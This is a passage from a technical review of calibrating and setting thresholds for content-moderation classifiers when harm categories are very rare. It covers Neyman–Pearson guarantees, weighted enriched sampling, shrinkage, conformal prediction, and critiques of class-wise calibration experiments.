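The previous section's formulas assumed that the operator knows how often prompts with a given score are harmful. The operator has to estimate this from labelled prompts, and a random sample contains very few from a rare category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI and threatening hate in 0.017%. At those rates, an operator would expect 10,000 random prompts to include four cases of self-harm and fewer than two of threatening hate.

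### Why the rarest class pays most

A single correction for all categories draws on every labelled example, so chance has little effect on it. But it will be wrong for any category whose scores are off in a different way from the rest, and more data won't fix this error, which is called bias. Using a separate correction for each category removes the bias, but each correction rests on fewer examples and so has higher variance, meaning it would change more if it were estimated from another sample.

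The two kinds of per-class recalibration run short of data in different ways. The class-wise calibration of Panchenko and colleagues groups items by their top predicted category, so a category that is seldom the top prediction gets very few items. One-vs-rest recalibration uses all the items for every category, but for a rare category nearly all of them are negatives. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which only 10 of 10,000 calibration images belonged to the class examined.

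Extra negatives help very little. Suppose the operator already knows the slope of a Platt correction and only has to estimate the shift $b$. The information in the data about $b$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all items, which cannot exceed the sum of $p$, the expected number of positives $n_+$. The standard error of $b$ is therefore at least about $1/\sqrt{n_+}$, however many benign prompts the operator adds. With 5 positives, the 95% interval for the odds extends at least a factor of 2.4 either side of the estimate. With 22 positives, about as many as *Llama Guard*'s self-harm evaluation data would include, the factor is 1.5, and with 200 it is 1.15.

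Most corrections have more to estimate than one shift:

| Correction | Numbers to fit for $K$ classes | With 13 classes |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all | 1 | 1 |
| Class-wise temperature scaling | $K$ | 13 |
| One-vs-rest Platt scaling, or vector scaling | $2K$ | 26 |
| One-vs-rest beta calibration | $3K$ | 39 |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 182 |
| A 20-bin histogram for each class | $20K$ | 260 |

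Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own slope and shift before the softmax, and matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on the logits of all the classes. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) fitted these corrections to seven kinds of model on 65 tabular datasets. Plain matrix scaling made log loss worse on almost half of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, it raised the log loss of five neural networks by 8 to 38, while dividing all the logits by a single temperature lowered it for all five.

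The problem is easiest to see in histogram binning, which estimates each bin's score separately. If a bin has 250 labelled prompts and five are harmful, the corrected score is 2%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.65% to 4.6%. An operator who wants to block prompts with more than a 1% chance of being harmful cannot tell whether to block the ones in this bin. Reducing the margin of error to about a fifth of the estimate would require roughly 96 positives in that bin. At a base rate of 0.017%, finding even five positives across all bins requires labelling about 29,000 random prompts.

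The operator also cannot easily check whether a correction has helped. Panchenko and colleagues warn that class-wise ECE is a high-variance estimate even with around 200 test items per class, because most bins then hold very few items.

### Limiting false alarms

An operator that doesn't need probabilities can skip the correction and set its threshold directly from held-out scores. But a threshold that just meets a false-positive limit on the sample is about as likely to exceed that limit on new data as to meet it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, they set each threshold at the score that 5% of the benign sample exceeded. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation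 did no better.

Their solution belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps one kind of error with high probability and then makes the other as small as possible. Sort the scores of $n$ held-out benign prompts from lowest to highest and block only prompts that score above the $k$-th. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is then at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

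To see why, imagine the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all benign prompts exceeds. The operator's threshold is too low only if it falls below this point, which requires that at most $n-k$ of the $n$ sampled scores exceed it. Each exceeds it with probability $\alpha$, and the formula adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-k$. The strictest choice is the highest benign score, $k=n$. It fails only if all $n$ scores are below the point, so

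$$P(\text{false-positive rate}>\alpha)\le(1-\alpha)^n.$$

If the threshold is set at the highest score among $n$ benign prompts, the chance that the false positive rate exceeds its limit $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives $n\ge\ln 0.05/\ln(1-\alpha)$. A limit of 5% takes 59 benign prompts and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if a threshold at the highest score can't provide the guarantee, no lower threshold can. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this rule, with a default limit of 10% at 90% confidence, which takes 22 examples.

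A larger sample allows a less strict threshold. For a 5% limit, an operator with 100 benign scores can use the second highest as the threshold, with a 3.7% risk of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 scores, it can use the 39th highest, which leaves 3.8% of the sample above the threshold.

Benign prompts are easy to find, and the operator doesn't have to label them all. It can sort a few thousand random prompts by score and read down from the top until it reaches the first benign one. At a base rate of 0.017%, 3,000 prompts contain about 0.5 harmful prompts on average, so nearly all the unread prompts are benign and count towards $n$. Checking for a false-positive rate as low as 0.015%, which the previous section's filter needed for 50% precision, takes only about 20,000 prompts. Measuring precision also takes fairly little labelling, since the operator can label a random sample of the prompts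 the filter flags.

### Limiting missed harm

The operator can apply the same rule in reverse to guarantee recall, by blocking everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of $n$ held-out harmful prompts. The chance that the filter misses more than a share $\beta$ of all harmful prompts is then at most $(1-\beta)^n$, so 59 harmful prompts guarantee a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. But harmful prompts are hard to find. At a base rate of 0.017%, the operator needs on average 59/0.00017, or about 347,000, random prompts to find 59 harmful ones.

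| Highest acceptable error rate | Examples needed | Random prompts, if the examples are benign | Random prompts, if the examples are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about 14 | 82,000 |
| 10% | 29 | about 29 | 171,000 |
| 5% | 59 | about 59 | 347,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 299 | 1.76 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 2,995 | 17.6 million |

At 30 seconds per prompt, 347,000 labels would take about 2,900 hours. The guarantee covers only recall, so if one of the 59 harmful prompts has an unusually low score, the threshold drops to that score and the filter may block a lot of harmless text.

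Tong and colleagues had few examples of the rare class when they applied their rule to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where they wanted to limit missed killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, and the rule keeps half of those for setting the threshold. The best of three classifiers could, with 90% confidence, limit misses to at most 20% of the killings if the user accepted false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

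Both versions of the rule assume that the examples of a class are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Fifty-nine variations on one user's prompt are not independent. Harmful prompts probably come in such clusters more often than benign ones, because people who attack a filter tend to try many rewordings.

An operator can therefore limit false alarms in a rare category with an afternoon's labelling. Guaranteeing recall or calibrated probabilities is harder because it requires harmful examples, including ones the classifier scores low, and the low base rate means the operator has to search for them.

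### Enriched samples and their weights

An operator can find harmful prompts faster by labelling high-scoring prompts more often than low-scoring ones. This changes the mix, so it has to weight each labelled prompt by the inverse of its probability of selection. If the operator labels one in ten prompts from some group, each of them stands for ten. With $y_i=1$ for a harmful prompt, $s_i$ for its score and $\pi_i$ for its selection probability, the estimated recall at threshold $t$ is

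$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge t}y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}.$$

Consider again the filter that flags 1,153 of a million prompts and catches 153 of the 170 harmful ones. Suppose that 14 of the 17 misses are among the 20,000 prompts just below the threshold. The operator labels all the flagged prompts, half of those 20,000, and 10,000 of the rest:

| Score group | Prompts | Labelled | Weight | Harmful prompts found | Estimated total |
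|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,153 | 1,153 | 1 | 153 | 153 |
| Just below | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Low | 978,847 | 10,000 | 97.9 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 167 harmful prompts and a recall of 153/167, or 92%, compared with a true recall of 90%. It took 21,153 labels instead of a million.

The estimate is weakest in the last row. The low group contains three harmful prompts, and there is about a 3% chance that the sample includes one of them. That one prompt would count as 98, and the estimated recall would fall to 58%. Finding none in 10,000 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 293 harmful prompts in the low group and a recall of 33%. Enrichment makes the typical estimate much better, but it can't rule out harm that the classifier misses entirely.

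Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend that platforms sample by score group when reporting recall under the EU's rules, since labelling a plain random sample would be extremely expensive. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier increases the number of labels needed. In a simulation for a text classifier, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with drawing 60 items from each of ten score bands. Using score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours giving each item its own selection probability, which usually reduces the variance more than sampling by group. Fewer methods suit very small budgets because,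 as *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out, earlier active-learning and stratified methods assume hundreds or thousands of labels.

Pinterest has run such a system daily for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, to which the engineers add a small constant. The constant keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, because no weight can make up for items that the sample could never include. The dashboards also report an effective sample size,

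$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which falls when a few items carry most of the weight. Applied to the harmful prompts in the example above, with one unlucky find in the low group, the formula reduces 161 prompts to an effective sample of about 7.

The operator may also need the weights to fit a recalibration, depending on how it chose the prompts. If it chose them only by the score it is correcting, the share of harmful prompts at each score is the same in the enriched sample as in live traffic, so enrichment alone does not inflate the corrected scores. But if it also favoured prompts for another reason connected with harm, such as user reports, the corrected scores will tend to be too high for live traffic unless the fit is weighted. The operator can make this adjustment if it recorded the selection probabilities when collecting the data. OpenAI's active learning,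 covered under "Deployed moderation systems and their per-category thresholds", also favours high-scoring and uncertain prompts, but Markov and colleagues use it to improve training data. Past moderation decisions raise a similar problem. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) notes that platforms often review the highest-scoring content first, so items without a verdict tend to have low scores. Reweighting by score group can remove the bias only if, among items with the same score, whether an item was reviewed is unrelated to whether it is harmful.

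Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. This makes labelling 347,000 prompts much more practical, but errors then become the main obstacle. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the apparent violations are false. The false share is much higher at a base rate of 0.017%, where the same labeller would mark about 347 benign prompts in the sample as harmful, alongside the 59 real cases. If any of these false positives had a very low score, the recall rule would set the threshold there. The operator can remove them by rechecking only the 400 or so prompts marked harmful, but this doesn't recover harmful prompts that the labeller missed.

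### Borrowing examples from other categories

Instead of collecting more examples, the operator can let similar categories share a correction. Patel and colleagues fit one correction to the merged one-vs-rest datasets of several classes. On ImageNet, their binning method reached an ECE of 0.020 with a shared correction using 1,000 images, compared with 0.033 with separate corrections using 25,000 images. The uncorrected classifier had an ECE of 0.036.

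Sharing one correction across classes mattered even more for standard methods when only 1,000 images were available, or about one positive per class. Separate isotonic regressions raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.126 and cut accuracy from 80.3% to 77.8%. A shared one lowered ECE to 0.021 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Platt scaling raised ECE either way, to 0.096 with separate corrections and 0.042 with a shared one.

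Sharing a correction across categories introduces bias. If a raw score of 0.6 means a 50% chance of harassment but a 1% chance of a threat, a correction that pools equal numbers of both gives 25.5%, which is wrong for each. Patel and colleagues looked for the point where this bias starts to matter by comparing score distributions on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten equally common classes. For most classes, the shared data remained the better approximation at every sample size tested. For one class, its own data became better once the sample exceeded 2,000 images, or about 200 of that class. Their test with unequal classes used house-number digits with frequencies between 6% and 19%, and they shared corrections only among digits of similar frequency. Moderation categories are much rarer, and similar base rates don't imply similar errors, since a classifier could overrate self-harm instructions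 and underrate threatening hate even if both were equally rare.

Shrinkage is a compromise between shared and separate corrections. Berta and colleagues first fit one temperature for all classes, then let each class depart from it, with a penalty that grows with the departure. A common class has enough data to overcome the penalty, while a rare one stays close to the shared correction. Across the 65 tabular datasets, this method had the best average rank on log loss, with a statistically significant lead over every alternative. It lowered log loss by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for a single temperature, while matrix scaling without the penalty raised it by 0.064.

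In a simplified version, a penalty as strong as the data from 20 positives multiplies the unpenalized estimate of the shift by roughly $n_+/(n_++20)$. Suppose a category needs a shift of −4, which would turn a raw score of 0.9 into 0.14. With 200 positives the fitted shift is about −3.6, but with 5 it is only −0.8, and the score of 0.9 becomes 0.80. When positives are scarce, shrinkage therefore prevents extreme corrections but also removes most of the correction the category needs. An operator can reduce this problem by first applying the base-rate formula of Saerens and colleagues, if its assumptions are plausible, and then using the data to estimate only the remaining shift.

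### Class-conditional conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers guarantees on recall without estimating probabilities. It returns a set of possible labels for each item and chooses a threshold so that the set includes the true label with a given probability, such as 90%. Including a harmful category in the set amounts to flagging the item for it. With one threshold for all classes, the guarantee holds only on average. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), sets built this way included the true label for 89.8% of ImageNet images overall, but for only 50.8% of the images of water jugs.

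The class-conditional version computes a separate threshold from each class's own examples. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of a class, it needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ examples, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, it includes the class in every prediction set, which for a moderation filter would mean flagging everything. These numbers are much lower than the 59 of the Neyman–Pearson rule because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. With 10 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the score of the worst-scoring example, and the same formula as before gives a chance of $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, that true coverage is below 80%. With 19 examples and a 95% target, the chance of falling short of the target is 38%.

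Ding and colleagues pool data here too. Their clustered version groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per group. If the distributions within a group differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (the largest gap between their cumulative curves), each class still has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs with very unequal classes, they compared the three versions with an average of 50 calibration examples per class:

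| Thresholds | Average gap from 90% coverage | Average number of labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 7.0 points | 3.2 |
| One per class | 5.8 points | 148.7 |
| One per cluster | 5.7 points | 3.7 |

Separate thresholds got closer to the target coverage than a single threshold, but only by returning sets too large to use. Clustering achieved the same coverage with fewer than four labels per set. But a class needs enough examples to show which cluster it belongs to, at least nine for 90% coverage. Classes with fewer go into a "null" cluster, which uses one threshold for all classes together and gives no guarantee for each class. An operator could instead group these classes by meaning, for example by putting threatening harassment with harassment. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) tests such groups, taken from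 a known hierarchy of classes, although groups based on scores suit conformal prediction better.

As a rough guide, Ding and colleagues suggest using a single threshold for all classes when most have fewer than 10 examples, and a shared threshold for each cluster of classes when they have around 20 to 75 examples each. Once even the rarest class has about 100 examples, they suggest a separate threshold for each class, regardless of imbalance. At a base rate of 0.017%, finding 100 examples would take about 588,000 random prompts.

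## Experiments on class-wise calibration with balanced and imbalanced data

The claim that class-wise calibration helps most on imbalanced data dates from 2022, when Panchenko and colleagues tested the method on an imbalanced dataset with five classes. Class-wise ECE fell by 9% to 22%, depending on which of four corrections they used, though one of the four helped more on balanced data. But the rarest class made up 10% of the imbalanced dataset, nearly 600 times the share of threatening hate in OpenAI's sample of user prompts.

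### Grouping items by their top class

The method applies to classifiers whose scores sum to 1. It has three steps:

1. Sort held-out labelled items into groups by their top-scoring class.
2. Fit one correction to each group, using only the items in that group.
3. For each new item, find the top-scoring class and apply that group's correction to all of the item's scores.

If $c$ is an item's list of scores and $\rho_k$ is the correction for group $k$, the corrected scores are

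$$r_{\text{cw}}(c)=\rho_{\operatorname{argmax}(c)}(c).$$

Suppose a filter has the classes benign, harassment and self-harm, and temperature scaling gives $T=1$ for the benign group and $T=2$ for the self-harm group. A prompt with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 belongs to the self-harm group, so its self-harm score falls from 0.60 to 0.47. A prompt with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 belongs to the benign group and keeps its self-harm score of 0.3.

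Class-wise temperature scaling fits one parameter per group. Beta calibration fits a three-parameter one-vs-rest curve for each class, and the class-wise version repeats this within every group. It therefore requires 25 curves and 75 parameters for 5 classes, and 169 curves and 507 parameters for 13 classes.

Two prompts with almost the same scores can get very different corrections if "benign" is slightly ahead in one and "self-harm" in the other. Panchenko and colleagues accept these jumps because accurate classifiers, especially overconfident ones, rarely give their top two classes similar scores. Such prompts may be rare in moderation too, but they are often the ones for which the choice of threshold matters.

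The theoretical case for the method starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of deep neural networks. The network maps all training items of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the scores, an item of class $i$ then has logits of roughly

$$\ell\approx R\Big(e_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j\Big),$$

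where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The item's own class gets a logit of $R$, and every other class gets $-R/(K-1)$. With five classes, the top score is 0.97 if $R=4$ and 0.9998 if $R=8$. Training keeps increasing $R$ even after the pattern has formed, which makes the network overconfident on new items. Dividing all the logits by a temperature has the same effect as reducing $R$, and Panchenko and colleagues see this as the reason temperature scaling works so well on neural networks.

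They argue that corrections based on all classes together tend to treat every class alike, although some may be more overconfident than others. Fitting each group separately lets $R$ shrink by a different amount for each class. However, the formula has the same $R$ for every class, so neural collapse alone is no reason to expect such differences. Neural collapse also describes neural networks, whereas the paper's imbalanced experiment uses a random forest, which is made of decision trees and has no layers where the pattern could form.

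The paper also introduces a "reduced" correction, which treats calibration as a yes-or-no problem of whether the top prediction is right, regardless of its class. The correction uses a yes-or-no method to change the top score from $s$ to $r(s)$, then splits the remainder equally among the other classes, giving each $(1-r(s))/(K-1)$. Panchenko and colleagues prove that the resulting ECE is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the calibration error left in the yes-or-no problem and $\delta$ is the share of items whose corrected top score drops below $1/K$.

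Splitting the remaining probability equally among the other classes suits ECE, which depends only on the top score, but it would do damage in content moderation. Suppose a filter with 13 classes gives a prompt 0.88 for benign, 0.11 for self-harm and almost nothing for the rest. If the correction leaves the benign score at 0.88, each of the other 12 classes gets 0.01, and the evidence of self-harm disappears. A weighted version avoids this by dividing the remainder in proportion to the original scores. In the paper's tests, the weighted version lowered class-wise ECE on document images but raised it for the random forests with beta calibration, isotonic regression and histogram binning.

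The "class-wise reduced" method combines the two ideas by fitting a yes-or-no correction of the top score in each group.

### Results on six datasets

For their main experiment, Panchenko and colleagues generated two datasets of 60,000 items with five classes, one balanced and one in which the classes made up 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the data. They trained a random forest on half of each dataset and used the other 30,000 items for six-fold cross-validation, fitting each correction on five sixths of the items and testing it on the remaining sixth, in rotation. The forests were right about 89% of the time but had an ECE of about 0.23 before any correction.

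The experiments also used four real datasets. DeiT, an image model, sorted scanned documents into 16 equally common classes, and ResNet56 classified the photographs in CIFAR-10. DistilBERT, a small language model, labelled film reviews as positive or negative. LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, separated malicious program files from harmless ones.

Each table cell gives the percentage change in ECE, then in class-wise ECE, from replacing the ordinary version of a correction with its class-wise version. Negative numbers are improvements.

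| Model and data | Classes | Temperature | Beta | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, imbalanced | 5 | −3 / −9 | −52 / −22 | −25 / −14 | −19 / −15 |
| Random forest, balanced | 5 | +1 / 0 | −60 / −31 | −7 / −12 | −1 / −10 |
| DeiT, documents | 16 | −27 / −10 | −36 / −12 | +7 / +1 | −10 / −5 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −13 / −4 | +15 / +4 | +38 / +10 | −16 / −17 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 2 | −5 / +15 | +30 / +1 | +2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
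| LightGBM, program files | 2 | −15 / −33 | −6 / −6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Every figure for the imbalanced dataset is an improvement, but it is less clear whether imbalance was the reason. Beta calibration's class-wise ECE improved by 22% on the imbalanced data but by 31% on the balanced data. Isotonic regression and histogram binning did slightly better on the imbalanced data, by 3 and 5 percentage points, but the results varied by about as much between folds. Only temperature scaling did better there by a larger margin, improving by 9% on the imbalanced data and not at all on the balanced data. But on ordinary ECE, isotonic regression and histogram binning gained much more from class-wise fitting on the imbalanced data. All these comparisons rest on one random forest for each of two generated datasets.

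The temperature column is also the only one that clearly compares a shared correction with separate ones. Ordinary beta calibration already fits a separate curve for each class, so its 22% measures what grouping by top class adds to one-vs-rest recalibration, not what an operator would gain by moving from one correction for all categories to one per category.

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the imbalanced data, the ordinary corrections had already reduced ECE from about 0.23 to between 0.014 and 0.025. Beta calibration's 22% improvement is a drop in class-wise ECE from 0.0099 to 0.0077. Class-wise temperature scaling ended at 0.016, worse than ordinary histogram binning at 0.009. For this random forest, choosing a better type of correction mattered more than fitting the correction by group.

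The imbalance was also mild. The rarest class had about 3,000 of the 30,000 evaluation items, and about 2,500 of these were available for each fit. A category with a base rate of 0.017% would have about five items in the same evaluation set and, on average, fewer than one in each test fold. An experiment of this size could not show whether the scores for such a category were right, let alone whether a separate correction had improved them.

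Panchenko and colleagues report only ECE and class-wise ECE for these comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether the corrected scores were better predictions overall. In the CalArena benchmark of Berta and colleagues, binning often reduced calibration error but made predictions worse overall.

Results on the other datasets were mixed. Across all 24 comparisons in the table, class-wise fitting lowered class-wise ECE in 14, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in two. The paper's summary is more favourable, stating that one of the proposed methods beat the ordinary correction in almost every case. But this relies on picking the best of three variants (reduced, class-wise and class-wise reduced) after seeing the results, and an operator would have to choose one beforehand.

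On CIFAR-10, class-wise isotonic regression raised ECE by 38% and class-wise beta calibration by 15%. Too little data is a likely cause, since the test set has 10,000 images and four-fold cross-validation leaves 7,500 for fitting, or about 750 per group.

DistilBERT is the only text classifier in the study and so the closest to a moderation model. No class-wise correction lowered its class-wise ECE, and class-wise temperature scaling raised it from 0.112 to 0.129. Class-wise beta calibration raised ECE by 30%, but the results varied so much between folds that this could be chance. The ordinary corrections worked badly here too, leaving a class-wise ECE of 0.11 to 0.14, compared with less than 0.02 on every other dataset.

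The reduced correction did better on DistilBERT, where it lowered class-wise ECE by 16% to 17% with beta calibration, isotonic regression and histogram binning. With two classes, this correction pools the "positive" and "negative" verdicts, which assumes that a "positive" verdict with 90% confidence is right as often as a "negative" one with the same confidence. That assumption failed for the program files, where the correction raised class-wise ECE from less than 0.0004 to about 0.005 with isotonic regression and histogram binning.

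### Why yes-or-no scores gain little

Class-wise histogram binning gave exactly the same results as ordinary histogram binning on both two-class datasets. The two classes' scores sum to 1, so the top class depends only on whether the score for one of them is above or below 0.5. Grouping by top class therefore splits the scale at 0.5, where histogram binning with 20 equal-width bins already has a boundary. Each bin lies entirely within one group, so fitting the groups separately doesn't change the share of positives in any bin.

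Isotonic regression hardly changed for a similar reason. The cut makes a difference only if one of its merged steps would have crossed 0.5.

Temperature scaling gains more flexibility because it can use one temperature for scores below 0.5 and another for scores above. On the program files, this lowered class-wise ECE by a third, to 0.0039. But the ordinary versions of isotonic regression and histogram binning both brought it below 0.0004, about a tenth of that.

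Moderation services that judge each category separately, and guard models with two answer tokens, produce a yes-or-no score for each category. An operator can already fit a one-vs-rest correction to each of these scores. Class-wise calibration would only add a separate correction on each side of 0.5, and if the category is rare, nearly every prompt would score below 0.5. The split could also reverse the order of prompts. If the lower correction turns 0.49 into 0.30 and the upper one turns 0.51 into 0.10, the operator would block the prompt with the lower raw score first. The improvements on five-class data are therefore not evidence that separate corrections will help a multi-label moderation system.

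### When almost every prompt is benign

A multiclass moderation filter can use the method as designed, but its groups would be extremely unequal in size. For example, a set of 100,000 labelled prompts might include 17 threats. The filter might rank "threat" highest for 40 prompts, 10 of them real threats, and "benign" highest for 99,000, including the other seven threats. These numbers are invented, apart from the base rate of 0.017%. The correction for the threat group would then be estimated from 40 prompts, and the correction for the benign group from 99,000 prompts that contain almost no threats.

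Prompts in the threat group have a 25% chance of being real threats, so an operator using the earlier threshold of 0.01 would block them with or without an accurate correction. The difficult decisions concern prompts with a threat score of around 0.01, nearly all of which are in the benign group.

The temperature of the benign group therefore largely determines how many threats get through, but the seven threats in that group barely affect it. For example, a prompt might score 0.98 for benign and 0.02 for threat. If the best temperature for the group is 0.5, the threat score falls to 0.0004 and the operator allows the prompt. If the best temperature is 2, the threat score rises to 0.125 and the operator blocks it. A more flexible method could fit a separate threat curve within the benign group, but it would have only seven positives to fit the curve to.

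### Top-label calibration

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) had presented the idea of fitting corrections by top class a year earlier, motivating it with a medical example. A model tells half of its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first half and for everyone in the second. Overall accuracy is 60%, so ECE is zero, even though the 0.6 is wrong for every patient.

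Gupta and Ramdas call a classifier top-label calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy separately for each predicted class. Writing $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $H$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(Y=\hat Y\mid \hat Y,H)=H.$$

The corresponding error measure, top-label ECE, averages the gap between the two sides and is 0.4 in the medical example. The problem also occurs in real classifiers. When a ResNet-50 network gave its top prediction on CIFAR-10 a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy matched almost exactly, but predictions of one class were right only about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%. Across four networks, top-label ECE was often two to three times as high as ordinary ECE.

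Their remedy uses the same groups as Panchenko and colleagues but corrects only the top score, so it is the counterpart of the class-wise reduced method. They apply it with histogram binning. On CIFAR-10 it lowered top-label ECE from 0.026 to 0.020 on average over the four networks, and the largest gap in any class and bin from 0.41 to 0.09. On CIFAR-100 it raised top-label ECE from 0.115 to 0.139. They attribute this increase to classes that the networks seldom predicted, one of which was the top prediction for only 31 of the 5,000 calibration images. They expect binning to be competitive only with at least 200 held-out items per class.

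They also tried one-vs-rest histogram binning, which uses all 5,000 images for every class. It lowered average class-wise ECE from 0.0049 to 0.0030 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.0021 to 0.0016 on CIFAR-100, but only if they did not rescale the corrected scores to sum to 1. With rescaling, the averages were 0.0048 and 0.0023, almost no gain on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse than no correction on CIFAR-100. The gain without rescaling is encouraging for multi-label moderation, where scores don't need to sum to 1. However, each CIFAR-100 class makes up about 1% of the images, about 60 times the base rate of threatening hate.

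Gupta and Ramdas's best test of rare classes uses COVTYPE-7, a dataset of forest plots labelled with one of seven types of tree cover. The most common type accounts for 49% of the plots and is roughly 100 times as common as the rarest. They held out 40,671 plots for calibration, and the rarest type had only 183 calibration points. A random forest with about 95% accuracy had much higher top-label ECE on the three rarest types than on the others. Binning with about 100 plots per bin reduced the error and made it fairly even across the seven types. The errors for the rare types were higher with 50 bins for every type, which left fewer than four plots per bin for the rarest.

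Grouping by top class can help a class that makes up about half a percent of the data, provided that the correction is very simple. Here it was the simplest possible. With 183 plots and 100 per bin, the rarest type had a single bin, so every plot the forest assigned to it received the same corrected score. A moderation operator in the same position would learn how often the filter's "threat" verdicts are right, but could no longer set a threshold to separate stronger verdicts from weaker ones. The operator would also learn nothing about threats the filter had labelled as something else, since top-label calibration concerns only the predicted class.

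Gupta and Ramdas prove that, with $k$ calibration items in each bin, the expected top-label ECE is at most about $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, which is 0.1 for 50 items. The true error may be much smaller, but a bound of 0.1 is of little use to an operator with a threshold of 0.01.

### Later tests with rare classes

No one appears to have directly replicated the 2022 experiment, and CalArena leaves out grouping by top class. The closest successor is *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026). They fit a separate temperature or cutoff for each predicted class to estimate how well an image classifier performs on new, unlabelled data, and they published an early version of this method in 2022.

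Their explanation of why this helps is more specific than neural collapse. A network trained on imbalanced data often mistakes rare classes for common ones but seldom does the reverse. Its predictions of common classes therefore tend to be overconfident and its predictions of rare classes underconfident. A single temperature can make average confidence match average accuracy without correcting either error.

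Separate corrections for each class reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 6.64 to 5.81 percentage points across three image tasks. The average error of recall estimates fell more, from 20.4 to 15.0 points. On a test set containing only the two rarest of ten classes, the error of the accuracy estimates fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Precision estimates remained poor, although their average error fell from 31.2 to 27.0 points. When the positive class is extremely rare, Li and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as only indicative and checking them against a modest labelled sample.

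Two of the three tasks used versions of CIFAR in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Li and colleagues kept the validation sets balanced, so the rare classes had as many examples for fitting corrections as the common ones, which would not be true of a rare harm category. The balanced validation data may also account for some of the underconfidence. According to the base-rate formula of Saerens and colleagues, a model trained where a class is rare will give that class scores that are too low where it is common. Moderation usually involves the opposite change, from training data with many harmful examples to live traffic with very few. The third task, classifying skin lesions, did not use artificially balanced validation data.

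For classes with too few examples, Li and colleagues offer a version that applies the same correction to classes with similar numbers of predictions. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the weights of the classifier's last layer to predict a conformal threshold for classes that have no calibration examples at all. It notes that training typically uses up most examples of rare classes. The method still guarantees coverage only on average over all classes, so coverage for a rare harm category could fall well short of the target.

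Other experiments confirm that imbalance makes recalibration harder, but they don't show that separate corrections solve the problem. *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024) reports that the best temperature differs between classes and varies more among classes with less data. Some of this variation may be real, but temperatures estimated from few items would vary more even if every class needed the same one. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that most of the competing corrections became much worse on CIFAR-100 when the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100. For a category with a base rate of 0.017%, the ratio of other traffic to items in the category is almost 5,900.

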